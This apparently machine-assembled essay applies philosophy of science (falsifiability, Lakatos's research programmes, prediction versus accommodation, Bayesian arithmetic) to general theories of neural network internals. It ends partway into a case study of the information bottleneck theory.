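# When general theories of neural network internals become unfalsifiable through later refinement

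## Theories of network internals and what it means to test them

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind language models, image classifiers and most other systems that people now call artificial intelligence. Engineers choose a network's overall design and train it, and training produces a procedure that nobody wrote, such as one for turning a photograph into the word "cat". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure. Some of them have proposed general theories of how trained networks represent information and organize computation, and have changed those theories, sometimes a good deal, after results that did not fit. Scientists are supposed to revise theories in response to evidence, but revision can also let a theory survive any evidence. Telling useful revision from the kind that makes a theory unfalsifiable takes some knowledge of networks and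 some philosophy of science, where people have argued over the problem for more than a century.

### What a network computes

A network works on lists of numbers. A photograph goes in as the brightness of its pixels, and text goes in as numbers that stand for pieces of words. The numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function, often one that turns any negative result into zero. The single number that comes out is the neuron's activation. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, a constant b and a function f, it is

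a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 0. Inputs of 3 and 4 give a sum of 2, which the neuron passes to the next layer. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2, and the neuron outputs 0.

The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training, rather than an engineer, therefore determines what each neuron responds to, as the blogger elsiejang1 explains in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*. The essay also describes the usual way of picturing a layer's state, as a point in space. For a given input, the state of a layer with 100 neurons is a list of 100 numbers, which fix a point in a 100-dimensional space just as two numbers fix a point on a plane.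 Researchers call this space activation space.

Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat its whole calculation exactly. They can also intervene as often as they like, which means changing an activation inside the running network to see what it causes. But the weights don't provide a description short enough for a person to use to predict what the network will do on an unfamiliar input. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, whom elsiejang1 cites, call interpretability a "strange science" because its objects are fully specified, yet researchers still have to study them by experiment.

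Neurons and weights, the obvious parts of a network, are poor units for describing how it works. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that they often don't correspond to any one job. In image classifiers, for instance, researchers found single neurons that respond to cat faces, cat legs and the grilles of cars. Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs are called polysemantic. A network's outputs don't show how it works either, because many different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. A network that adds two-digit numbers, for example, might carry digits or might have memorized a table. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of molecules, cells or organs, depending on what they want to explain. If that holds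 for networks too, two theories that divide a network differently need not conflict, and a success for one is no evidence against the other.

### What makes a theory general

Many interpretability findings concern a single network. "This neuron in this image classifier responds to Donald Trump" is one. A theory of internals makes a claim about trained networks as a class, including those nobody has examined yet. Some examples, in a line each:

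- Each neuron detects one feature, meaning (roughly) one property of the input, such as an edge or a face.
- A network encodes each feature as a direction in activation space.
- A network can store more features than it has neurons, along directions that nearly do not interfere (superposition).
- As networks improve, they come to represent the world in more and more similar ways, even when their training differs.

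A true general theory of network internals would be very useful because it would apply to a new model before anyone had studied it. But exceptions to such a broad theory are easy to find, and when one turns up, the theory's defenders have to choose what to change.

### Risky predictions

Karl Popper came to the problem in Vienna in 1919, while working with the psychologist Alfred Adler. As Popper (1957) recalled in *Science*, he once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case easily, though he had never seen the child. Popper thought Adler could explain any case this way. In Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child both feel inferior. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt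 the rescue.

In the same year, Arthur Eddington's expedition confirmed Einstein's prediction that stars near the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Most people would have expected no such shift, and its definite absence would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, a property he called falsifiability. He held that a theory is better the more it rules out, and that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky. He also warned that a refuted theory's admirers can always rescue it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it, but that this lowers or destroys its scientific standing.

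That warning is too broad as it stands, because some rescues are good science. The reason goes back to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist who wrote before Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out his argument. No hypothesis implies an observation by itself. It does so only together with other assumptions, about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. A failed test therefore has this form:

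1. If the core C and the auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ are all true, then we will observe O.
2. We do not observe O.
3. So at least one of C, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Pierre Duhem argued that a failed prediction counts against the whole system of assumptions behind it rather than any single assumption. His example was the theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault's experiment indicated that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem held that physicists could still have kept the particles and changed other assumptions. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that a person can hold on to any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others. He did not think all such changes equally sensible, and he observed that people prefer the ones that disturb their other beliefs least.

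Suppose a researcher holds that each neuron detects one feature, and then finds what looks like a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to both cat faces and car grilles. This contradicts the theory only if we assume that people would recognize a single feature when they saw one. The researcher could keep the theory, drop that assumption, and propose that cat faces and car grilles share a visual property that English has no word for. This might be true, but it is a serious proposal only if the researcher can name other images that have the property and then check whether the neuron responds to them.

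### Anomalies and research programmes

Scientists do not drop a theory the first time an observation doesn't fit it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described most research as work inside a shared framework, or paradigm. In his account, researchers set aside observations that don't fit as anomalies, until so many accumulate that the field enters a crisis. If every misfit were a reason for rejection, Kuhn wrote, "all theories ought to be rejected at all times." Copernicus's astronomy shows that this patience can be justified. If the earth circles the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the farther ones over the year. Astronomers did not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, and by then they had long accepted that the earth moves.

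Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, as Popper did, wanted a standard that allowed for stubbornness but could still condemn it when it went on too long. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he quoted Kuhn's remark with approval but complained that Kuhn had turned the change from one paradigm to another into a kind of conversion, with no rules of reason behind it.

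Lakatos judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory. A research programme has a "hard core" that its defenders keep through every revision and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they are willing to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) distinguishes two ways in which a core may be unfalsifiable. The first is that its defenders decline to give it up, and the second is that it has few or no observable consequences on its own. Lakatos saw no fault in either. Newton's laws are an example of the second, since they can't be used to predict what will be in the sky tonight until someone adds the masses and positions of the planets.

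Lakatos called a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new version makes a novel prediction, and empirically progressive if at least some of those predictions turn out true. He called a series degenerating if it fails on either count. A novel prediction here means a consequence that played no part in building the theory, even if the fact was already known. Accommodation is agreement with a result that the theory was built or changed to fit. Philosophers dispute whether and why prediction deserves more credit than accommodation. Lakatos required success only "intermittently", a word he chose to leave room for people who stick doggedly with a theory.

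Changes of definition need special care because they can remove a conflict without anyone learning anything. Lakatos's best example is Euler's conjecture that in any polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4. A defender can reply that a hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron. If defenders give the same reply to every counterexample, the conjecture comes to mean only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds.

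Redefining a theory's terms can also open up new ways to test it. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times hydrogen's. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, but repeated purification did not produce a whole number, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the idea baseless. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school showed that two substances can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still have different atomic weights. What chemists had called pure chlorine was a mixture of such substances, and 35.5 was their average weight. This explanation rescued Prout's idea by changing the meaning of "pure element", but it also implied that physical methods should be able to separate substances that chemical methods could not.

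Prout's case also shows a weakness in Lakatos's standard, its lack of a deadline. Lakatos accepted that a defeated programme could recover, and held that scientists often recognize an experiment as decisive only decades later. His terms are good for grading a record of revisions but less helpful to someone who has to decide this year whether to rely on a theory.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice responded to a failed prediction by keeping Newton's laws and changing another assumption, and the two cases make a nearly perfect comparison. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working separately, kept the laws and gave up the assumption that the sun had only seven planets. Each calculated where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 observers found Neptune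 within about a degree of the predicted place.

Mercury's orbit also didn't match Newton's laws. Its closest point to the sun was advancing slightly faster than they predicted, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers searched for the planet, which was named Vulcan, but never found it. The discrepancy remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it without an extra planet.

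Before astronomers searched for Neptune and Vulcan, there was little to distinguish the two proposals. Each kept Newton's theory as its core, changed one auxiliary assumption, and predicted a body of a certain mass on a certain orbit, so a search could fail. Astronomers found Neptune but not Vulcan. A rule against saving theories with new assumptions would have rejected both proposals, while a rule that allowed any testable rescue would have accepted both as hypotheses and left astronomers to test them, which is roughly what happened. After the search for Vulcan failed, astronomers kept Newton's theory and lived with the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so.

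Lakatos invented a story in which a Newtonian explains a planet's unexpected orbit by proposing a second planet too small to see, then explains the failure to find that planet by proposing a cloud of dust, and so on. He told it in two ways. In the 1968 version, some of the guesses are confirmed, and he calls the result an outstanding success. In the version in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, a satellite finds no cloud, the magnetic field proposed to explain why it missed the cloud is not found either, and people may eventually stop mentioning the affair. Every step is testable in both versions, and someone who read only the proposals, without the results, could not tell the successful series from the failed one.

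### What "ad hoc" means

"Ad hoc" is the usual insult for a suspicious rescue, and people use it for several different faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports three senses that the philosopher Elie Zahar separated in 1973. A hypothesis is

- ad hoc₁ if it has no novel consequences compared with the version before it;
- ad hoc₂ if it has some, but nobody has verified any of them, either because the tests failed or because no one has run them;
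- ad hoc₃ if it comes from a change to the auxiliary assumptions that goes against the spirit of the programme.

The hypothesis that Neptune existed was ad hoc₂ until observers found the planet. The Vulcan hypothesis remained ad hoc₂ because Vulcan was never found. Neither hypothesis was ad hoc₁ or ad hoc₃. They were not ad hoc₃ because a Newtonian should respond to an unexplained orbit by looking for another massive body.

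Actual uses of the term "ad hoc" fit these senses badly. Physicists who believed that light travels through a medium, the ether, had to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley could not detect the earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald suggested that moving objects shrink along their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein called such hypotheses ad hoc, and Popper used this one as his example of a rescue that could not be tested independently. In 1959 Adolf Grünbaum showed that it did have a further consequence, which a later experiment had refuted, and Popper conceded the point. Schindler, who describes this history in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, adds that there is no sign that astronomers at the time considered the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc, even before they had independent evidence for it. He concludes that a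 lack of such evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hypothesis to be called ad hoc.

Christopher Hunt went further in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* and called the term "ad hoc" unhelpful. He argued that scientists apply it by personal taste and may retract it when new data come in. Friederich, Harlander and Karaca, in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc-hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*, respond with the example of the Higgs mechanism, the part of particle physics that accounts for the masses of elementary particles. Physicists had called it ad hoc both because no one had found the particle it predicts and because it needs many adjustable numbers that only experiment can supply. The discovery of the particle at CERN in 2012 resolved the first complaint but not the second. Friederich and colleagues conclude that the charge rests on working principles of the field, and they seem right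 about that. But the episode also supports Hunt, since physicists were using one word for two complaints with different remedies. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* gives another definition, under which a solution is ad hoc if no explanation supports it or if it does not diagnose the problem.

For theories of network internals, it is more useful to ask what the new version rules out that the old one allowed, and whether anyone has tested whether that prediction holds. From here on, this report uses "ad hoc" only in Zahar's first sense, for a refinement that removes an anomaly but has no further testable consequence.

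### False, vague, or protected

Critics of a theory often conflate complaints that require different evidence. One complaint is that the theory is false. Newton's account of Mercury's orbit, for example, is false, and it was precise enough for astronomers to measure its error. To show that a theory is false, a critic needs a failed prediction and good reason to trust the auxiliary assumptions behind it.

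Vague wording can also make a theory hard to test. Popper wrote that astrologers word their prophecies so loosely that hardly anything could count as a failure. He put Freud's and Adler's theories in a separate class, as compatible with any human behaviour, yet thought that much in them might be correct. Showing that a theory is untestable therefore does not show that it is wrong. To show that it is untestable, a critic needs a pair of opposite results that the theory would accommodate equally well. In theories of neural networks, the vagueness often comes from a single word. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use "feature" sometimes for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Until a researcher says which is meant, it is hard to know what would show that a network lacks a given feature.

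The remaining charge is that a theory's defenders would accept no result against it. Even a true and precise theory can have such defenders, and nobody can detect them by reading the theory. Popper's example was Marxism, which began with testable predictions. When some of these failed, its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Lakatos used his distinction between a theory and a series of theories to explain how people could call Marxism both irrefutable and refuted. Events had refuted the theory, but the series continued. The evidence for this charge is the history of revisions and, above all, what the defenders said beforehand would change their minds. By Lakatos's standard, keeping a theory's core after one or several bad results is ordinary science. But Popper, in Lakatos's summary, considered it intellectually dishonest to refuse to name any result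 that would count against the theory.

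## Why a successful prediction can count for more than a later fit

Lakatos wanted revised theories to make novel predictions, and gave no credit for agreement that a theorist had arranged after the fact. Most people share this preference, but it is hard to justify, because a theory and a result stand in the same logical relation whichever came first. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1840s, partly because they have meant different things by "novel".

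### What "novel" means

Popper counted a prediction as novel if nobody knew the fact when the theorist proposed the theory. This is easy to check from the dates, but it gives odd results. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein's theory accounted for it, so by Popper's test the agreement was not novel. If they had been less careful and had noticed the drift only afterwards, the same agreement would have counted as a novel prediction.

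In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem that guided the theorist. His example relied on a slightly different condition, that Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to build his theory. John Worrall developed this second condition, novelty of use, and most philosophers now work with it. Critics object that a theory's standing should not depend on what its inventor was thinking. Whether a theorist used a fact is also harder to check than when the fact was discovered. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then predicts that such evidence will be found. They think such deception is rare. A bigger problem is that honest theorists who know a result may fit their theories to it without noticing.

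Worrall's later test is whether the theorist needed a fact to construct the theory, whether or not she used it, so the test depends little on how she actually worked. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers had known this since antiquity, but Copernicus did not need it to build a theory in which the earth and the planets circle the sun. The backward motion follows from that arrangement, because the earth periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, had to give each planet an extra circular motion and adjust it to match the observed backward motion. Worrall therefore counts the backward motion as predicted evidence for Copernicus's theory and as fitted evidence for Ptolemy's.

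Alan Musgrave suggested in 1974 that a consequence of a theory is novel if the best available rival does not share it. Mercury's drift counts as novel for general relativity by this definition, because it did not follow in any straightforward way from Newton's mechanics. If two theories of network internals both imply that changing a certain activation will change the network's output, a successful intervention gives no reason to prefer either one, however early somebody predicted it.

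### Whether fitted evidence counts at all

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher and historian of science, held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. That is too strong, since Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune but is false. John Stuart Mill thought such successes deserved no special credit. He wrote in 1843 that they were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers valued them so highly.

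In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why people believe in it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data, he argued, usually has a reason for it from earlier knowledge, and the data add to that support, whereas a hypothesis built just to fit the data may have no support except the fit. In his view, a mere guess gains no support from having been proposed first.

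At the other extreme, some philosophers have held that a theory gets no support from evidence its inventor built it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the null support thesis and quotes Ronald Giere's argument that facts used to construct a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting" it. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn that contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone makes 1,000 draws, putting the ticket back each time, and 620 are black. The obvious hypothesis is that about 62% of the tickets are black, give or take 3 percentage points. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was constructed from them.

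Giere's argument confuses two claims, as Deborah Mayo pointed out. The first is that a hypothesis read off from the draws will fit them however they come out. This is true, since 300 black tickets would have led to an estimate of 30%. But Giere's argument needs the second claim, that the hypothesis would have fitted the draws whether it was true or false. This is wrong, because if only 40% of the tickets were black, about 400 of the 1,000 draws would have been black, and the hypothesis of 62% would not have fitted them. Mayo's own example is a teacher who calculates the average of a class's test scores. The teacher's claim about the average is built from the scores, but it could hardly fit them if it were false. More generally, Mayo (2014) argues that a hypothesis built to fit some data may still have faced a severe test, which is a test that it would probably fail if it were false.

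Mayo's argument also applies to assumptions that scientists change after an awkward result. During the 1919 eclipse, astronomers obtained three sets of measurements, and one seemed to contradict Einstein's theory. They discarded it on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks the evidence about the mirror tested that explanation severely, so she doesn't see it as the kind of rescue Popper warned about. The history is disputed, and Robert Hudson has argued that there was good reason to doubt the explanation, but both sides rightly focus on the mirror.

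The null support thesis has a worse consequence for revised theories. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) considers a theory that predicts many results and whose defenders then modify it to fit one more. Because they designed the new version to fit all of these results, the null support thesis implies that none of them support it. The old version keeps all its support, even though it may get the latest result wrong. The thesis should be rejected because it always penalizes correcting a mistake.

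### Coin tosses and the periodic table

Most defenders of prediction now grant that fitted evidence counts for something, but they disagree about why prediction should count for more. Strong predictivism is the view that prediction counts for more in itself. Weak predictivism is the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more credible, such as a reliable method behind it. Few people defend strong predictivism, since nobody has explained how a theory's origin could matter in its own right.

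*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) contains the best-known case for weak predictivism. Someone watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, lists the results, and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Someone else predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be correct. Both people have now made the same claim about all 100 tosses. But the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at about one half in the first scenario and nearly one in the second.

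A calculation supports them. Maher assumes, for simplicity, that a person's method is either perfect or no better than guessing. The probability of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. If there was one chance in a billion before the tosses that the person with the list had a perfect method, then after 99 successes the odds are roughly 6 × 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of the perfect method. Reading back 99 known results provides no such evidence.

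Maher thought chemists had reasoned in the same way about Dmitri Mendeleev. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements in his periodic table and described three undiscovered ones that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical at first, but after finding gallium and scandium they expected the third, germanium, which was discovered in 1886. Maher argues that the evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64, too small a change to explain such a shift in opinion unless the two successful predictions carried special weight. Historians are less sure. Douglas and Magnus note that Mendeleev's table also made good sense of facts already known, and that it remains unclear whether this or his predictions persuaded his colleagues.

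In Marc Lange's version of the coin story, the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Someone who has only watched them can continue the pattern, and we trust that person about as much as someone who predicted the tosses in advance. Lange concludes that what matters is whether the parts of a claim are connected. Successfully predicting a random-looking sequence is evidence of a connection we haven't spotted, but we don't need that evidence when we can already see the connection.

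Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, similarly objects that coin guessers keep their methods to themselves, while scientists publish their theories and evidence. He imagines a simple theory that some geological event makes an earthquake more likely. One scientist derives it from accepted geology and then finds that worldwide records agree. Another starts from the same records, arrives at the same theory, and then notices that accepted geology supports it. When the theory and all the evidence are visible, Syrjänen sees no reason to trust one scientist more than the other. He seems right about this case, but it is unusually easy because the theory makes a single claim and a reader can see everything that supports it.

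### Fitting the noise

When a theory is more complicated, a reader may not be able to tell whether its inventor has fitted it too closely to the data. Data contain errors, and a curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through almost every point on a graph, errors included, and then do badly on new points. Statisticians call this overfitting. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) uses it to explain the appeal of prediction. The paper compares two invented scientists who have the same data. Penny Predictor bases her theory on part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator uses all the data from the start. If we know nothing else about their theories, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

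A reader who can see both theories can check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober rely on a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable numbers. Suppose a straight line, with two adjustable numbers, has a log probability of −52, and a wavy curve with nine has −48. The wavy curve fits better, but the line wins by −54 to −57. Once we have the scores for Penny's and Annie's theories, according to Hitchcock and Sober, it no longer matters who predicted what. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting.

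Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, breaks even this modest argument into two inequalities between probabilities and finds no good reason to believe one of them. He criticizes the inference from a successful prediction to how the theory was built. The statistical danger of overfitting remains whether or not that inference works.

For theories of network internals, a more serious limitation is that Akaike's formula applies to models whose adjustable parts can be counted. Douglas and Magnus point out that Hitchcock and Sober's examples concern the step from raw measurements to a pattern, such as estimating a desk's width from a tape measure reading. A desk's width is not a theory. Hitchcock and Sober do suggest that a theory's basic commitments can be treated as adjustable numbers, but it is hard to say what k should be when a researcher changes the definition of "feature".

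Theories can go wrong through what Peter Lipton called fudging, which means bending a theory to fit a known result. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This fitted the result but conflicted with nearly everything else they believed about matter. Someone who predicts a result has no opportunity to fudge the theory to fit it. Readers can easily spot some fudging, as with negative weight, but Lipton argued that scientists are imperfect judges of it and may think their own repairs more natural than their colleagues do. The fact that a theory was fitted to the evidence is therefore a reason to examine it more closely.

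### Problems with prediction

Syrjänen objects that philosophers have overlooked the vices of prediction while listing those of accommodation. To discuss overfitting, he imagines two researchers who each have two independent datasets of 200 points. One fits a model to the first dataset and predicts the second reasonably well. The other fits a model to all 400 points. Both use cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Syrjänen sees no reason to prefer the model that made the prediction, and thinks the one fitted to more data may well be better. He grants prediction a modest advantage when readers know little about the model, the sample is small, and it is unclear whether there is a real effect. A general theory of neural networks based on experiments with a handful of networks is in a similar position.

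A researcher who tests 20 unrelated hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold has about a 64% chance of at least one false success, and could then present that success as the planned result. Mayo uses this danger to argue that researchers should state their hypotheses first. But Syrjänen replies that a researcher who has already made a prediction can still drop inconvenient data points, try several statistical tests, or stop collecting data when the results happen to look favorable. Researchers can also make 20 predictions and report only the one that worked. Making a prediction in advance doesn't protect against these practices unless readers also learn about the failures.

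The harm such searching does depends on the field. Colleagues will probably dismiss a false pattern if it clashes with well-established knowledge. But background knowledge can also be so loose that many false patterns look plausible, a condition Syrjänen calls "accommodative plasticity". Researchers who study network internals have no accepted general theory that would rule out most proposals in advance, and they can choose among many layers, networks and measures. Their field therefore seems to have a good deal of plasticity, which is a reason for caution about both fitted and predicted results.

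Dellsén argues that accommodation also has an advantage. People who fake or manipulate data usually do so to support a hypothesis, which they can't do before the hypothesis exists. When a theorist builds a hypothesis around existing data, the data are therefore more likely to be genuine, which makes the hypothesis somewhat more credible. Dellsén does not reject weak predictivism, since a theory can gain in one way from prediction and in another from accommodation. The advantage of accommodation is probably small where anyone can download a network and repeat the measurement. It is larger when a measurement involves many choices, because a researcher who already has a theory to defend may make choices that favour it.

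### Counting the versions

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. On the background view, which is what people would expect without any new theory, each has probability 0.1. Outcome 7 occurs.

A fixed theory gave outcome 7 a probability of 0.9, while the background view gave it 0.1. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these probabilities, 9, so observing outcome 7 multiplies the theory's odds against the background view by 9. If those odds were 1 to 10 before the experiment, they are now 9 to 10.

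A flexible theory comes in ten versions, all equally likely beforehand. Each version gives a different outcome a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other nine. Its defenders look at the result and adopt version 7, which fits as well as the fixed theory does. But the probability that the flexible theory as a whole gave to outcome 7 is

(1/10 × 0.9) + (9/10 × 0.1/9) = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1.

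The Bayes factor is 1, so if the odds of the flexible theory against the background view were also 1 to 10 before the experiment, they are still 1 to 10 after it.

Version 7's share of the flexible theory's probability has risen from 10% to 90%, and its odds against the background view have risen from 1:100 to 9:100. But the combined odds of the other nine versions have fallen from 9:100 to 1:100, so all of version 7's gain came from them and none from the background view. Worrall describes real cases this way. If light is a wave, a physicist can work out the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The bands support a particular version of the wave theory only if something else supports the wave theory itself.

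The calculation doesn't depend on whether the version or the result came first. The fixed theory and version 7 both have a Bayes factor of 9, and their final probabilities differ because version 7 started with a tenth of the probability. Howson used this point against predictivism, and the arithmetic is correct. The figures would be the same if somebody had picked version 7 at random before the experiment. In practice, though, we rarely know how a theorist chose a version. If she named version 7 in advance and was right, that is some evidence that she had a reason for choosing it, as with Maher's list of coin tosses.

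Now let version 7 face a second experiment, again with ten outcomes that are equally likely on the background view. Each version again favours a different outcome with probability 0.9, and for any given version the two experiments are independent. Version 7 favours outcome 3, and outcome 3 occurs. The flexible theory had by then given it a probability of

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1/9) ≈ 0.811,

so the Bayes factor is about 8.1. The odds of the whole theory against the background view rise from 1 to 10 to about 8 to 10. Any other outcome would have cut them to about a fifth of what they were. Having used up the first result to choose a version, the theory earns almost as much from the second as a fixed theory would.

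The price of fitting the first result depends on how many versions were available:

| Equally likely versions | Bayes factor from the fitted outcome | Bayes factor from the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 8.1 |

A theory with only two versions gets about half as much support from a result it was adjusted to fit as it would have from predicting that result. The same is true of a theory with many versions if the one that fits had half of the probability beforehand, perhaps because it was the natural change for a defender to try. So the null support thesis, which holds that a theory gets no support from a result it was adjusted to fit, is close to the truth for a theory that could have fitted anything but badly wrong for one that had few ways to change.

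If version 7 and the other versions all assign the second experiment's outcomes the same probabilities as the background view, the Bayes factor is 1 whatever happens, as it is for an ad hoc refinement, and the experiment provides no evidence for the theory. But if all ten versions give outcome 3 a probability of 0.9, observing it gives a Bayes factor of 9 in favor of the theory as a whole, whichever version is right. Evidence for the core of a theory has to come from predictions that all its versions share, or from a fitted version's success in a new setting.

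To judge a revised theory, we need to know how many other revisions its defenders could have made just as easily, and what the chosen revision rules out that the old theory allowed. Nobody can count the possible revisions of a real theory, but it often helps to imagine that the awkward result had come out differently. For example, defenders might propose that the neuron responds to both cat faces and car grilles because they share a visual property with no name. If it had responded to cat faces and violins, or to cat faces and staircases, they could have proposed the same thing. Agreement with the actual pair is therefore almost no evidence for the proposal. Researchers still need to test whether the neuron responds to new images that have the property. Preregistration, which means publishing the list of images before running the network, would let other people confirm that the description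 came before the results.

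## The information bottleneck: a prediction that depended on the measurement

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed a theory in which neural networks learn by discarding information. In a network that labels photographs, for example, a good layer keeps whatever helps predict a label such as "cat" and discards the rest. Two years later the theory led to a claim about how training proceeds. Experiments confirmed the claim, then contradicted it, then confirmed it again, and the results depended heavily on how the experimenters measured information.

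### Information in a layer

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who has to identify one of eight equally likely pictures needs three yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. The general formula for the uncertainty about X, or its entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value. The mutual information between an input X and a layer's state T is the average amount by which seeing T reduces the uncertainty about X:

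I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains.

Suppose that four of the eight pictures show cats, and that the label Y is "cat" or "not cat". If a layer has a different state for every picture, it has 3 bits of information about the picture and 1 bit about the label. If it has one state for all the cats and another for the remaining pictures, it has only 1 bit about the picture but still 1 bit about the label, which is all the task requires. The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby published with two colleagues in 1999, favours the layer with two states. It looks for the representation that minimizes

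I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where a larger β gives more weight to predicting the label. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a well-trained network come close to this optimum.

### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on very small networks. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of twelve binary digits, and a mathematical rule assigned each to one of two classes. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from twelve neurons to two. Each hidden neuron used the tanh function, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, with large positive sums ending up close to 1 and large negative sums close to −1. To calculate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

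Fifty networks trained from different random starting weights went through the same two phases. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands more passes, they slowly lost information about the input, although nothing in the training procedure explicitly rewarded simpler representations.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to noise. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates each small change to the weights from a random sample of the examples. Once the error is small, the differences between samples outweigh the average correction, and the weights drift almost at random. They argued that this drift erases details of the input that don't affect the label. They also believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning, so it would largely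 explain why networks generalize, or do well on examples from outside the training data.

These claims could be tested. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought the two phases were a general property of training, asked for checks on larger problems, and expected the transition to be sharper in larger networks. In a network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, they measured only the noise. They found the same shift towards random drift and argued that it was enough for compression to occur. A network with the shift but no compression would therefore count against their argument. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, however, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression.

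### A change of activation function

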